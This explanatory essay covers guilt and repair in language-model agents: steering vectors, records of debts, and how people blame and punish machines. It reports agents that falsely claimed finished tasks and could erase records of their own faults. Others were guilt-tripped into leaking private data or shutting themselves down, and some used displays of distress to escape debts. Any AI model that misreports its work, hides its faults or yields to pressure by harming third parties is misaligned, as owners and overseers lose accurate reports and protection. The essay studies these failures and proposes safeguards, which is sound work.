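A more dependable design records the debt outside the model. An ordinary program can store the separate entries for victims described earlier and include them in the model's input before every relevant decision, however many fisheries reports come in between. The model's emotion concepts could still affect how A words its apology or how readily it offers to pay, but the record of the debt would not depend on them.

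Language-model agents already have files that could hold records of guilt. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe agents they tested in February 2026, which had long-term memory files and daily logs. The agents could edit their files, including their own operating instructions, so an agent could in principle erase a record of guilt by deleting a line. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. A program that records guilt should therefore reduce an entry only after the program itself has confirmed that the agent made amends, and the agent should not have permission to change the entry.

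The record and the vector could also check each other, if a "guilty" vector turned out to be reliable:

| | Record shows an unpaid debt | Record shows no debt |
|---|---|---|
| **"Guilty" vector active** | let the agent propose a repair | look for a false accusation, a missing entry or a text about someone else's guilt |
| **"Guilty" vector quiet** | remind the agent of the debt | no action |

Anthropic suggests a similar use for vectors such as "desperate", as a warning that prompts closer scrutiny of what the model produces.

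### Telling a model how it feels, and steering it

The simplest way to give a language model an emotion is to tell it that it has one. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared this with steering, mostly in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Jonathan Gratch, one of the researchers, also helped create the EMA model of appraisal.

In one test, the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble. When the prompt named no emotion, it took the gamble almost exactly when the gamble paid more on average. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When the prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more, even when gambling would lose on average. Steering moved the model's choices in the same directions, but less strongly, and the model still responded to the size of the payoffs.

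The written reasoning differed too. A model told in its prompt that it was afraid reasoned calmly, treating the fear as one of the facts of the case, while a steered model's reasoning took on an emotional tone. Tak and colleagues suggest that prompting draws on the model's theory of how frightened people behave, whereas steering is more like putting the model into the state and seeing what it does.

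A model prompted with "you feel guilty" might act out a stereotype of a guilty person and hand over everything it had, whether it owed 1 unit or 8. Steering might allow smaller adjustments, but its effects were less reliable. Both methods also made the model's preferences slightly less consistent, especially when the emotion was stronger, and nobody can infer a guilt weight from choices that contradict one another.

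Tak and colleagues did not test guilt or elevation, but several of their results concern punishment and generosity:

| Emotion given to the model | Task | Result in the model | Same direction as in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | decide blame and punishment in legal cases | harsher punishment | yes |
| Disgust or sadness | accept or reject unfair offers | more rejections | yes |
| Sadness | share money with a stranger | larger gifts | yes |
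| Anger, by steering | set a level of welfare assistance | more assistance | no |

Anger reduces the assistance people would give to welfare recipients, but Tak and colleagues' anger vector increased the assistance a language model would give. They suggest that the vector may combine personal anger with moral outrage, which would explain the difference. Someone angry at a rude clerk may have less patience with the poor, while someone outraged by poverty wants to relieve it.

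If that explanation is right, a designer who steers a model with an "anger" vector and expects indignation could get either indignation or personal anger. The designer could instead build two vectors from matched stories that differ only in the victim. In one set the narrator is cheated of his wages, and in the other he sees an employer cheat a stranger. Comparing the vectors would show whether the model separates the two emotions. Batson and colleagues found them hard to separate in people's own reports of anger.

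Tak and colleagues also found that emotions influenced the model more when it reasoned, because it could find arguments for the choice the emotion favoured. So a long, orderly justification for a penalty is not evidence that anger played no part in the decision.

### Steering generosity

Two studies steered a model's generosity directly, which bears on both guilt and elevation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in the dictator game. They compared the model's activations after two prompts that differed in a single word:

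| Description of the decision-maker | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4% |
| "Generous" | 49.1% |
| "Selfish" | 22.1% |

People give about 28% on average in this game. The model already gave close to half, so the "generous" prompt added less than 3 percentage points, while the "selfish" prompt removed 24. The contrast between the two prompts is therefore better evidence of how to make this model selfish than of how to make it unusually kind.

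Zhang and colleagues then broke the activations down into simpler features and swapped the values of some of them between the two conditions. The features with the largest effect are also active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Giving these features their "selfish" values under the "generous" prompt cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap between the prompts. Doing the same to features associated with quick, emotional judgements cut it by 1.0 point.

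A vector built from both kinds of feature also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In a trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered away from it. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not just increase every number the model gave.

Human elevation also carries over from one kind of good deed to another, but the researchers added this vector directly, without showing the model an admirable act. A closer test would give the model a story about an admirable act, measure whether its activations move along the generosity vector, and check whether it then gives more to a stranger who is not in the story. If the vector produces the extra generosity, removing that movement should cancel the effect.

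In the ultimatum game, where one player can reject the other's offer and leave both with nothing, steering towards generosity raised both the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept. The steering vector seems to strengthen a standard of fairness that the model applies to others as well as itself. A designer who used it to make an agent more generous would also make the agent reject more offers.

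Zhang and colleagues found that 89.9% of the features they classified by sentiment were negative, and they suggest that the model's generosity may have more to do with avoiding states such as guilt than with seeking moral satisfaction. Their results give this idea little support. These features promoted words such as "hate" and "sad", which are not specific to guilt, and changing the sentiment features had little effect on how much the model gave. Changing the strategy features, which promoted words such as "split", "equal" and "minimal", had a large effect.

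### Sounding sorry and paying

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, came closer to testing repair. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic answers:

vector = average of (activations in altruistic answer − activations in non-altruistic answer)

They then added it to the activations with a strength β (beta), where 0 means no steering:

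new activations = old activations + β × vector

In Apology, one of their games, the model reads that it previously caused another player to lose $100 and then states how much it will pay in reparations. Another language model rated how altruistic each reply sounded. When β rose from 0 to 5, the ratings tripled but the payments rose by only 50%. For example, a reply that scored 20 and paid $40 without steering would score 60 and pay $60 at β = 5, which is $40 less than the victim lost.

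The gap between words and actions was wider for a forgiveness vector, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, its replies tended to express more sympathy for the partner's difficulties and more interest in the benefits of investing. The rating model rated the steered replies as highly forgiving, although the partner received less money than without steering.

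An engineer who trained a model on such ratings would reward it for sounding sorry. Guilt should be measured by how much of the loss the victim gets back, with the wording scored separately if at all. Both the game and the ratings have limits, since the model had not really cost anyone $100 and the rater was a language model.

Steering away from altruism did not reliably make the model more selfish, and beyond a certain strength it increased the offers in two games. Sun and Zhang think that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so subtracting one does not add the other. The same could be true of guilt. Subtracting a "guilty" vector might make a model's behaviour confused rather than shameless, and subtracting a callousness vector might not make its behaviour contrite.

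A vector that predicts bad behaviour does not always offer a way to prevent it. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a self-published experiment on one small model, reports that suppressing vectors that predicted cheating did not consistently reduce it. The result needs replication, but in general a vector can predict a behaviour without causing it.

### When reproach becomes a lever

If a model responds to guilt, people can use guilt to influence it. In Shapira and colleagues' study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make language-model agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines. Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* reports that people could easily guilt-trip the agents into disclosing private information. The News International's *AI that feels ‘guilty’?*, citing an article in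 *Wired*, adds that some agents disabled their own functions when harshly criticised.

The study shows that such failures can happen, but its researchers looked for individual weaknesses and did not measure failure rates. They also let outsiders talk directly to the agents, against the software's security advice. "Guilt" describes the pressure people applied and is not evidence of what happened inside the models. A model trained to be helpful might give in to any persistent complaint, whether or not a "guilty" vector is active.

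Still, the behaviour has the worst features of human guilt. An agent that soothes an accuser by disclosing its owner's information makes amends in a way that harms a third person, as the people in de Hooge's experiments did. An agent that shuts itself down repairs nothing and abandons the people who depend on it, which may be what the accuser wanted.

An agent is vulnerable if it treats reproach as proof of harm. Suppose it has really harmed 10 of its 100 users, and 9 of them complain. If 9 of the other 90 also complain, through error or malice, a complaint has a 50% chance of being justified. If people then learn that complaining gets them favours, and 45 of the 90 do it, the chance falls to 9 in 54, or about 17%. Reproach becomes weaker evidence of harm the more the agent gives in to it. Arkin's ethical adaptor has a version of this problem, since criticism from friendly personnel can raise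 the robot's guilt.

An agent should respond to a complaint by starting an appraisal, without assuming the complaint is true. If the agent's logs show that it sent B the 8 units, it is not responsible for any shortfall and should register no guilt, however much harm B claims. B's tone should not affect the appraisal. If the logs are unclear, the agent can say so and pass the matter to a person.

The repair also needs limits that guilt can't change. An agent that owes B 8 units may pay B from its own budget, but the debt doesn't authorize it to reveal C's address, weaken a password or delete its owner's files. An accusation shouldn't alter these permissions. It would also help to decide in advance which repairs the agent may make alone, such as an apology, a correction or a small refund, because an agent under pressure is in a poor position to decide.

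Training the model never to show guilt would be a poor defence. Anthropic warns that suppressing emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. An agent that gives in silently is harder to supervise than one that first writes that it feels terrible.

### Distress as a signal between agents

Agents can apply the same pressure to one another. Suppose B asks A for the missing 8 units, and A replies that the request is causing it great distress. Agent C is watching and, like other language models, is quick to comfort people who are upset. C might take A's side and tell B to stop, even though A broke its promise. A's display of distress would then protect it from both guilt and indignation.

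Such displays may reflect something that affects behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* measured what it calls functional wellbeing in several ways and found that the measures agree more closely in larger models. It also reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can. For guilt, how they do so matters a great deal, because A can stop an unpleasant exchange with B either by paying the 8 units, which helps B, or by leaving the conversation, which does not.

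C therefore needs to judge whether A is in distress separately from whether A owes B anything. It can ask B to be civil and still support B's claim. It should also give B's loss the same attention whether or not B expresses distress, since otherwise agents could win disputes by using more moving language. A designer could test this by giving C the same dispute several times, changing only which agent says it is suffering, and checking whether C's judgement about the debt stays the same.

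<!-- Note to the editor: page S4 (the full Anthropic paper) is not used. The researcher's tool refused the paper and said not to seek it under another address, and whether that covers S4 is still your decision. The figures 212 and 303, the averaging and the removal of neutral components come from your brief; the rest of the Anthropic account comes from its summary page (S3) and, for sycophancy, S11. If you clear S4, its checks on "guilty" and "inspired" can go in. The November 2026 finding on agents that express distress is left out because no source for it was found. -->

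## Whether guilt without feeling is guilt, and how people respond to it

An agent can keep an accurate record of what it owes others, make amends and act more carefully afterwards without feeling anything. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent has guilt. On one view, guilt must hurt, so a program that subtracts a number from its score has guilt in name only. On the other view, guilt matters morally because of its role in recognising a wrong, repairing it and changing.

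Ordinary experience gives some support to both. Suppose the man who left his friend's bicycle unlocked buys a replacement cheerfully and never thinks about it again. The friend has a bicycle but may still be hurt, because he wanted the man to feel bad about what happened. If the man instead feels wretched for a month but does nothing, the friend would probably have preferred the replacement, even without the remorse.

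A programmer can reproduce much of what the pain of guilt does. In people, it makes a wrong hard to ignore, tends to last until something changes, and gives them a reason to make sacrifices to end it. A program can interrupt A's other tasks, keep A's debt to B open until A pays, and rank repayment above profit. This behaviour can't prove that the program feels anything. Anthropic, for example, found vectors for emotions in Claude but does not claim that Claude feels them.

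If A felt guilt, that would also change what its designers owe it. Setting the guilt weight too high makes A overcautious, and if A suffers from its guilt, the mistake also harms A.

### Guilt as an answer to other people's demands

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson connects guilt with the ways people hold one another responsible. He starts from how much people care about one another's intentions. If someone steps on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent him only in the second case.

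Strawson calls such responses reactive attitudes. They include resentment, indignation and guilt, which all involve a demand that people show one another some goodwill or regard. When A breaks its promise, B's resentment, C's indignation and A's guilt would express the same demand from the positions of victim, observer and wrongdoer.

People sometimes drop the demand and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They then see someone as a case to manage, treat or train, as they might see a person with a severe mental disorder. Most people take this attitude towards a faulty satnav, which they reset or replace without expecting it to be sorry.

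On Strawson's account, an operator who penalises A is only managing it. A comes closer to guilt if it treats B as entitled to complain, checks the complaint and repairs the harm because B has a claim on A. But Strawson was writing about attitudes that people feel, and it is unclear whether a program can show goodwill. His account explains what guilt is for but does not settle whether a state that is not felt could count as guilt.

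Companies raise the same problem. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, quote the philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, who consider whether a company must be capable of guilt and indignation to be a full moral agent. Björnsson and Hess argue that companies can have their own counterparts to these attitudes. A company has no nervous system, but it can admit a wrong, compensate the victims and change its procedures. The comparison with machines is imperfect, because a company consists of people who can feel guilty about what it did.

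In *Moral Appearances* (2010), Mark Coeckelbergh grants that robots lack feelings, and that robots which merely followed rules would resemble psychopaths. But people cannot inspect one another's minds, so they rely on how others appear to them. He concludes that a robot which convincingly appeared to have moral emotions might be good enough to take part in moral life.

The weakness of this argument is that appearances are better evidence in people than in machines. A person who looks remorseful has a body and a history much like the observer's own. A language model has learned from many written apologies and can easily produce another. Its behaviour over the following weeks is much better evidence than its tone.

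### Does the word "guilt" add anything to "penalty"?

A sceptic can accept all this and still object to the word "guilt". The formula for simple guilt subtracts a number from a payoff, as a parking fine does, and we don't say that drivers have a conscience because they budget for fines. Calling the number "guilt" might only make an ordinary calculation sound moral.

The objection that machine guilt is only a penalty under another name holds for some designs. Human guilt concerns a particular victim, depends on the person's responsibility for the harm and eases when the person repairs it. A penalty needs none of these features, so a machine's response should be called guilt only if it has them.

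| Design | Particular victim? | Sensitive to responsibility? | Relief through repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's ethical adaptor | no, one running total | partly, mainly through the robot's wrong predictions | no |
| Simple guilt | yes | partly, it leaves out what the agent could not avoid | no, it applies before the act |
| Hughes and colleagues' penalty for being ahead | no | no | partly, helping others narrows the gap |
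| Mehta and Shah's lottery agents | yes, the partner | partly, the chooser also pays for bad luck | no |
| Separate entry for each victim | yes | yes | yes |

The difference also affects A's behaviour in ways that could not be predicted from the penalty alone. Suppose A has kept the 8 units it promised to B, and an operator then offers it a chance to give 8 units to B or to a charity. If A has only received a penalty, neither payment will undo the loss, so A keeps its units. If A has an open entry for B, it gives the units to B rather than the charity. If it first learns that B had cancelled the promise, it closes the entry without giving B anything.

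As a sceptic could point out, an entry for B is arithmetically just a more complicated penalty, but engineers can now use the word "guilt" to work out what to test and what would count as a fault. "Repair obligation" would be just as useful to them, and would be a better label on a screen that customers see, because it doesn't suggest that the machine is suffering.

### Whom people blame

People already react to machines as if they could do wrong, whatever philosophers decide. Stuart and Kneer studied these reactions in 513 Americans, who each read about a potato farm where "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season made many people ill, and in others rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each of the 12 versions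 had about 43 readers.

Readers rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. What Jarvis knew mattered most, accounting for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. The kind of agent made almost no difference to how wrong the action seemed.

Readers were also about as willing to say that the robot knew what it was doing. Stuart and Kneer offered them more cautious wordings, such as "had information" or "knew" in quotation marks, but readers did not favour these for the robot. Readers may have imagined a science-fiction robot, since the story hardly described it. A "guilty mind" here means knowing about or wanting the harm, as in criminal law, and Stuart and Kneer did not ask whether the robot felt remorse.

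Strangely, when people fell ill, readers blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company, and less than they blamed the same robot when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They also warn that a machine that learns from blame could come to prefer riskier actions if people blame it less when it does more harm. This is another reason for an agent to treat blame only as a prompt for its own appraisal.

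The effect needs replication. The difference between harm and no harm was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Other research conflicts with it. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, describe a study in which 248 people consistently blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, especially for severe accidents. *How Humans Judge Machines* likewise reports that people judge machines more harshly than humans when the harm is physical, but judge humans more harshly when the problem is unfairness.

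Blame can also spread to machines that did nothing wrong. Manoli and colleagues had 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, who either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. Ezal's misconduct lowered people's moral opinion of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but did not change their opinion of humans in general when Ezal was human. An earlier experiment with 720 people compared chatbot assistants with human assistants and found no such difference, so the double standard may depend on how broad the group being judged is.

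### Whether punishing a machine satisfies anyone

People will also pay to punish a machine. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports that more than 6,000 participants in experiments by Eng and Yam retaliated against unfair algorithms as often as against unfair humans. In the underlying research, *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam also examined whether punishment left people feeling that justice had been done. In one study, people felt less satisfied after punishing a machine than after punishing a human, but two further studies replicated only some of the findings.

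Research on human offenders suggests why satisfaction might be lower. PsyPost's *Victims want to change not just punish offenders* describes work by Friederike Funk and colleagues, who found that punishment satisfies people when the offender comes to understand that the act was wrong. A machine that is fined and continues as before shows no sign of understanding this. In Eng and Yam's experiments, according to Dolan, people felt a stronger sense of justice when the machine sounded hurt or promised fairer offers.

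Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that people retaliate equally against AI and human partners. BlueSky Education's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds* describes a game in which a partner proposed to keep $0.90 of a dollar and give the participant $0.10. Rejecting the offer left both with nothing. People accepted it more often when they thought the partner was an AI. The researchers suggest that people may adapt to a partner they see as highly logical.

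People may also retaliate less when they think they can't change the machine. In a similar game, people who knew that their choices would train an AI were less willing to accept unfair offers, giving up money to teach it fairness even if they would never meet it again. An agent that visibly learns from a complaint might therefore give people what they want from punishment with less loss to everyone.

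Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* and found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they believed the agents had no mental states. Respondents did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or deliver retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which an agent would need to compensate a victim itself. Unless agents can own assets, the company or person behind the machine has to pay the compensation.

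The problem is most serious for weapons. Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* sets out the objection that when an autonomous robot causes harm, there may be no one to punish, because the programmers, the commanders and the machine are all not morally responsible. Arkin's ethical adaptor would shut down the robot's weapons, which might prevent further harm but would not give a bereaved family anyone to hold accountable.

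Unfair treatment by a machine may even weaken people's indignation at other people. In The Next Web (2024), researchers reported that people treated unfairly by an AI were later less likely to punish human wrongdoers than people treated unfairly by a human. They call this "AI-induced indifference".

### Exploiting machines without feeling guilty

The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a recurring "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. They are also more willing to exploit such a partner and feel less guilty about doing so.

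*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each played one round of a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game against a human or an AI. In the trust game, the first player could stop, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chose between giving both players 70 points and taking 100, which left the first player with nothing.

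A second player who exploits a trusting partner gains 30 points, and the partner loses 70. If the partner expects to get 70, the simple guilt model predicts that the second player will share when their guilt weight is above 30/70, or about 0.43. Someone with a weight of 0.5 for humans and 0 for machines would share with a human and take everything from an AI.

The American participants cooperated less with AIs than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. Karpus and colleagues had expected people in both countries to exploit AIs more than humans. According to LMU's *Philosophy*, a university news report on the study, the researchers attribute the difference to guilt. The study found an association between guilt and cooperation, but it did not manipulate guilt,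 and its American data came from an earlier experiment.

How people treat a machine also depends on who receives its winnings. In an online experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably kinder to a machine when they knew a human would get its earnings. But having a human beneficiary does not always prevent exploitation. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play prisoner's dilemmas against an artificial agent acting on behalf of a person. In single games, participants cooperated with the agent as often as with a human. In repeated games, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect when they expected it to cooperate.

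Results with newer or differently designed agents are more encouraging. In an experiment with 234 participants, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) paired people with GPT-5.2 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose from 49% without communication to 84% when people could chat with the model before play, no lower than with a human partner. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that the label "AI" did not predict how much people cooperated in groups. In a prisoner's dilemma, only about 10 to 20% of people defected on a partner they expected to cooperate.

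In an experiment with 1,152 people, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared selfish, cooperative and fair agents. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans do, although they sometimes broke promises they had made before the game. This suggests that people respond better to a machine that expects fairness in return than to one that is always generous. The result does not show that broken promises helped, so it gives designers no reason to add them.

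An agent with social guilt would struggle with many of the Americans in Karpus's study. If they exploited it without remorse, it would register no guilt and would defect in return. That response makes sense in a simulation but not at a shop's returns desk, where a limit on what the agent can give away would protect the shop without making the agent hostile to customers.

### Admitting an error without pretending to suffer

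People can treat a machine better when it shows moral emotions. In *Expression of Moral Emotions in Cooperating Agents*, de Melo, Zheng and Gratch (2009) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against two versions of a virtual character that followed the same strategy. One kept a neutral face, while the other showed gratitude, distress, remorse, reproach or anger, depending on how the game had gone. People cooperated more with the expressive version, but because that version showed several emotions, we can't tell how much remorse contributed. In another experiment, played for money, people still cooperated more with a human than with an agent that showed the same cooperative expressions.

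This influence makes displays of guilt worrying. The Andersons were concerned about robots deceiving vulnerable people, but such a display could deceive anyone. A customer who believes a chatbot is distressed may drop a fair complaint out of pity, and the company then profits from a feeling the chatbot may not have.

A display of guilt could also draw blame away from the people who built or deployed the machine. Stuart and Kneer expect companies to want to shift responsibility onto AI. The evidence on whether they would succeed is mixed. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. But in six experiments on discrimination, people wanted to punish an algorithm more when it seemed more human. An algorithm that says it is ashamed probably seems more human than one that reports an error, so it may attract blame that belongs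 to its owner.

Hiding errors would be worse. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant tells a man to take his tablets twice a day when the prescription says once. He needs to know at once that the advice was wrong, what to do about the extra tablets and whom to call. An assistant trained never to sound guilty might correct the dose in its next message without mentioning the mistake, and he could miss the change.

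A designer can have an assistant admit an error without claiming to suffer over it. An assistant that gave a man the wrong dose could write, "I gave you the wrong dose yesterday. The prescription is for one tablet a day. Please call the pharmacist now. They can also tell you how to make a complaint." Every part of this can be true. Adding "I feel terrible about this" would give the man nothing he can use, and nobody can currently verify that claim.

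A machine that doesn't claim to have feelings may lose some goodwill. In Eng and Yam's experiments, sounding hurt strengthened people's sense of justice, but so did promising fairer offers. A machine can make that promise honestly if its operator makes sure the offers change. Before the pharmacy's assistant promises to check every dose against the prescription, somebody has to add that check to the program.
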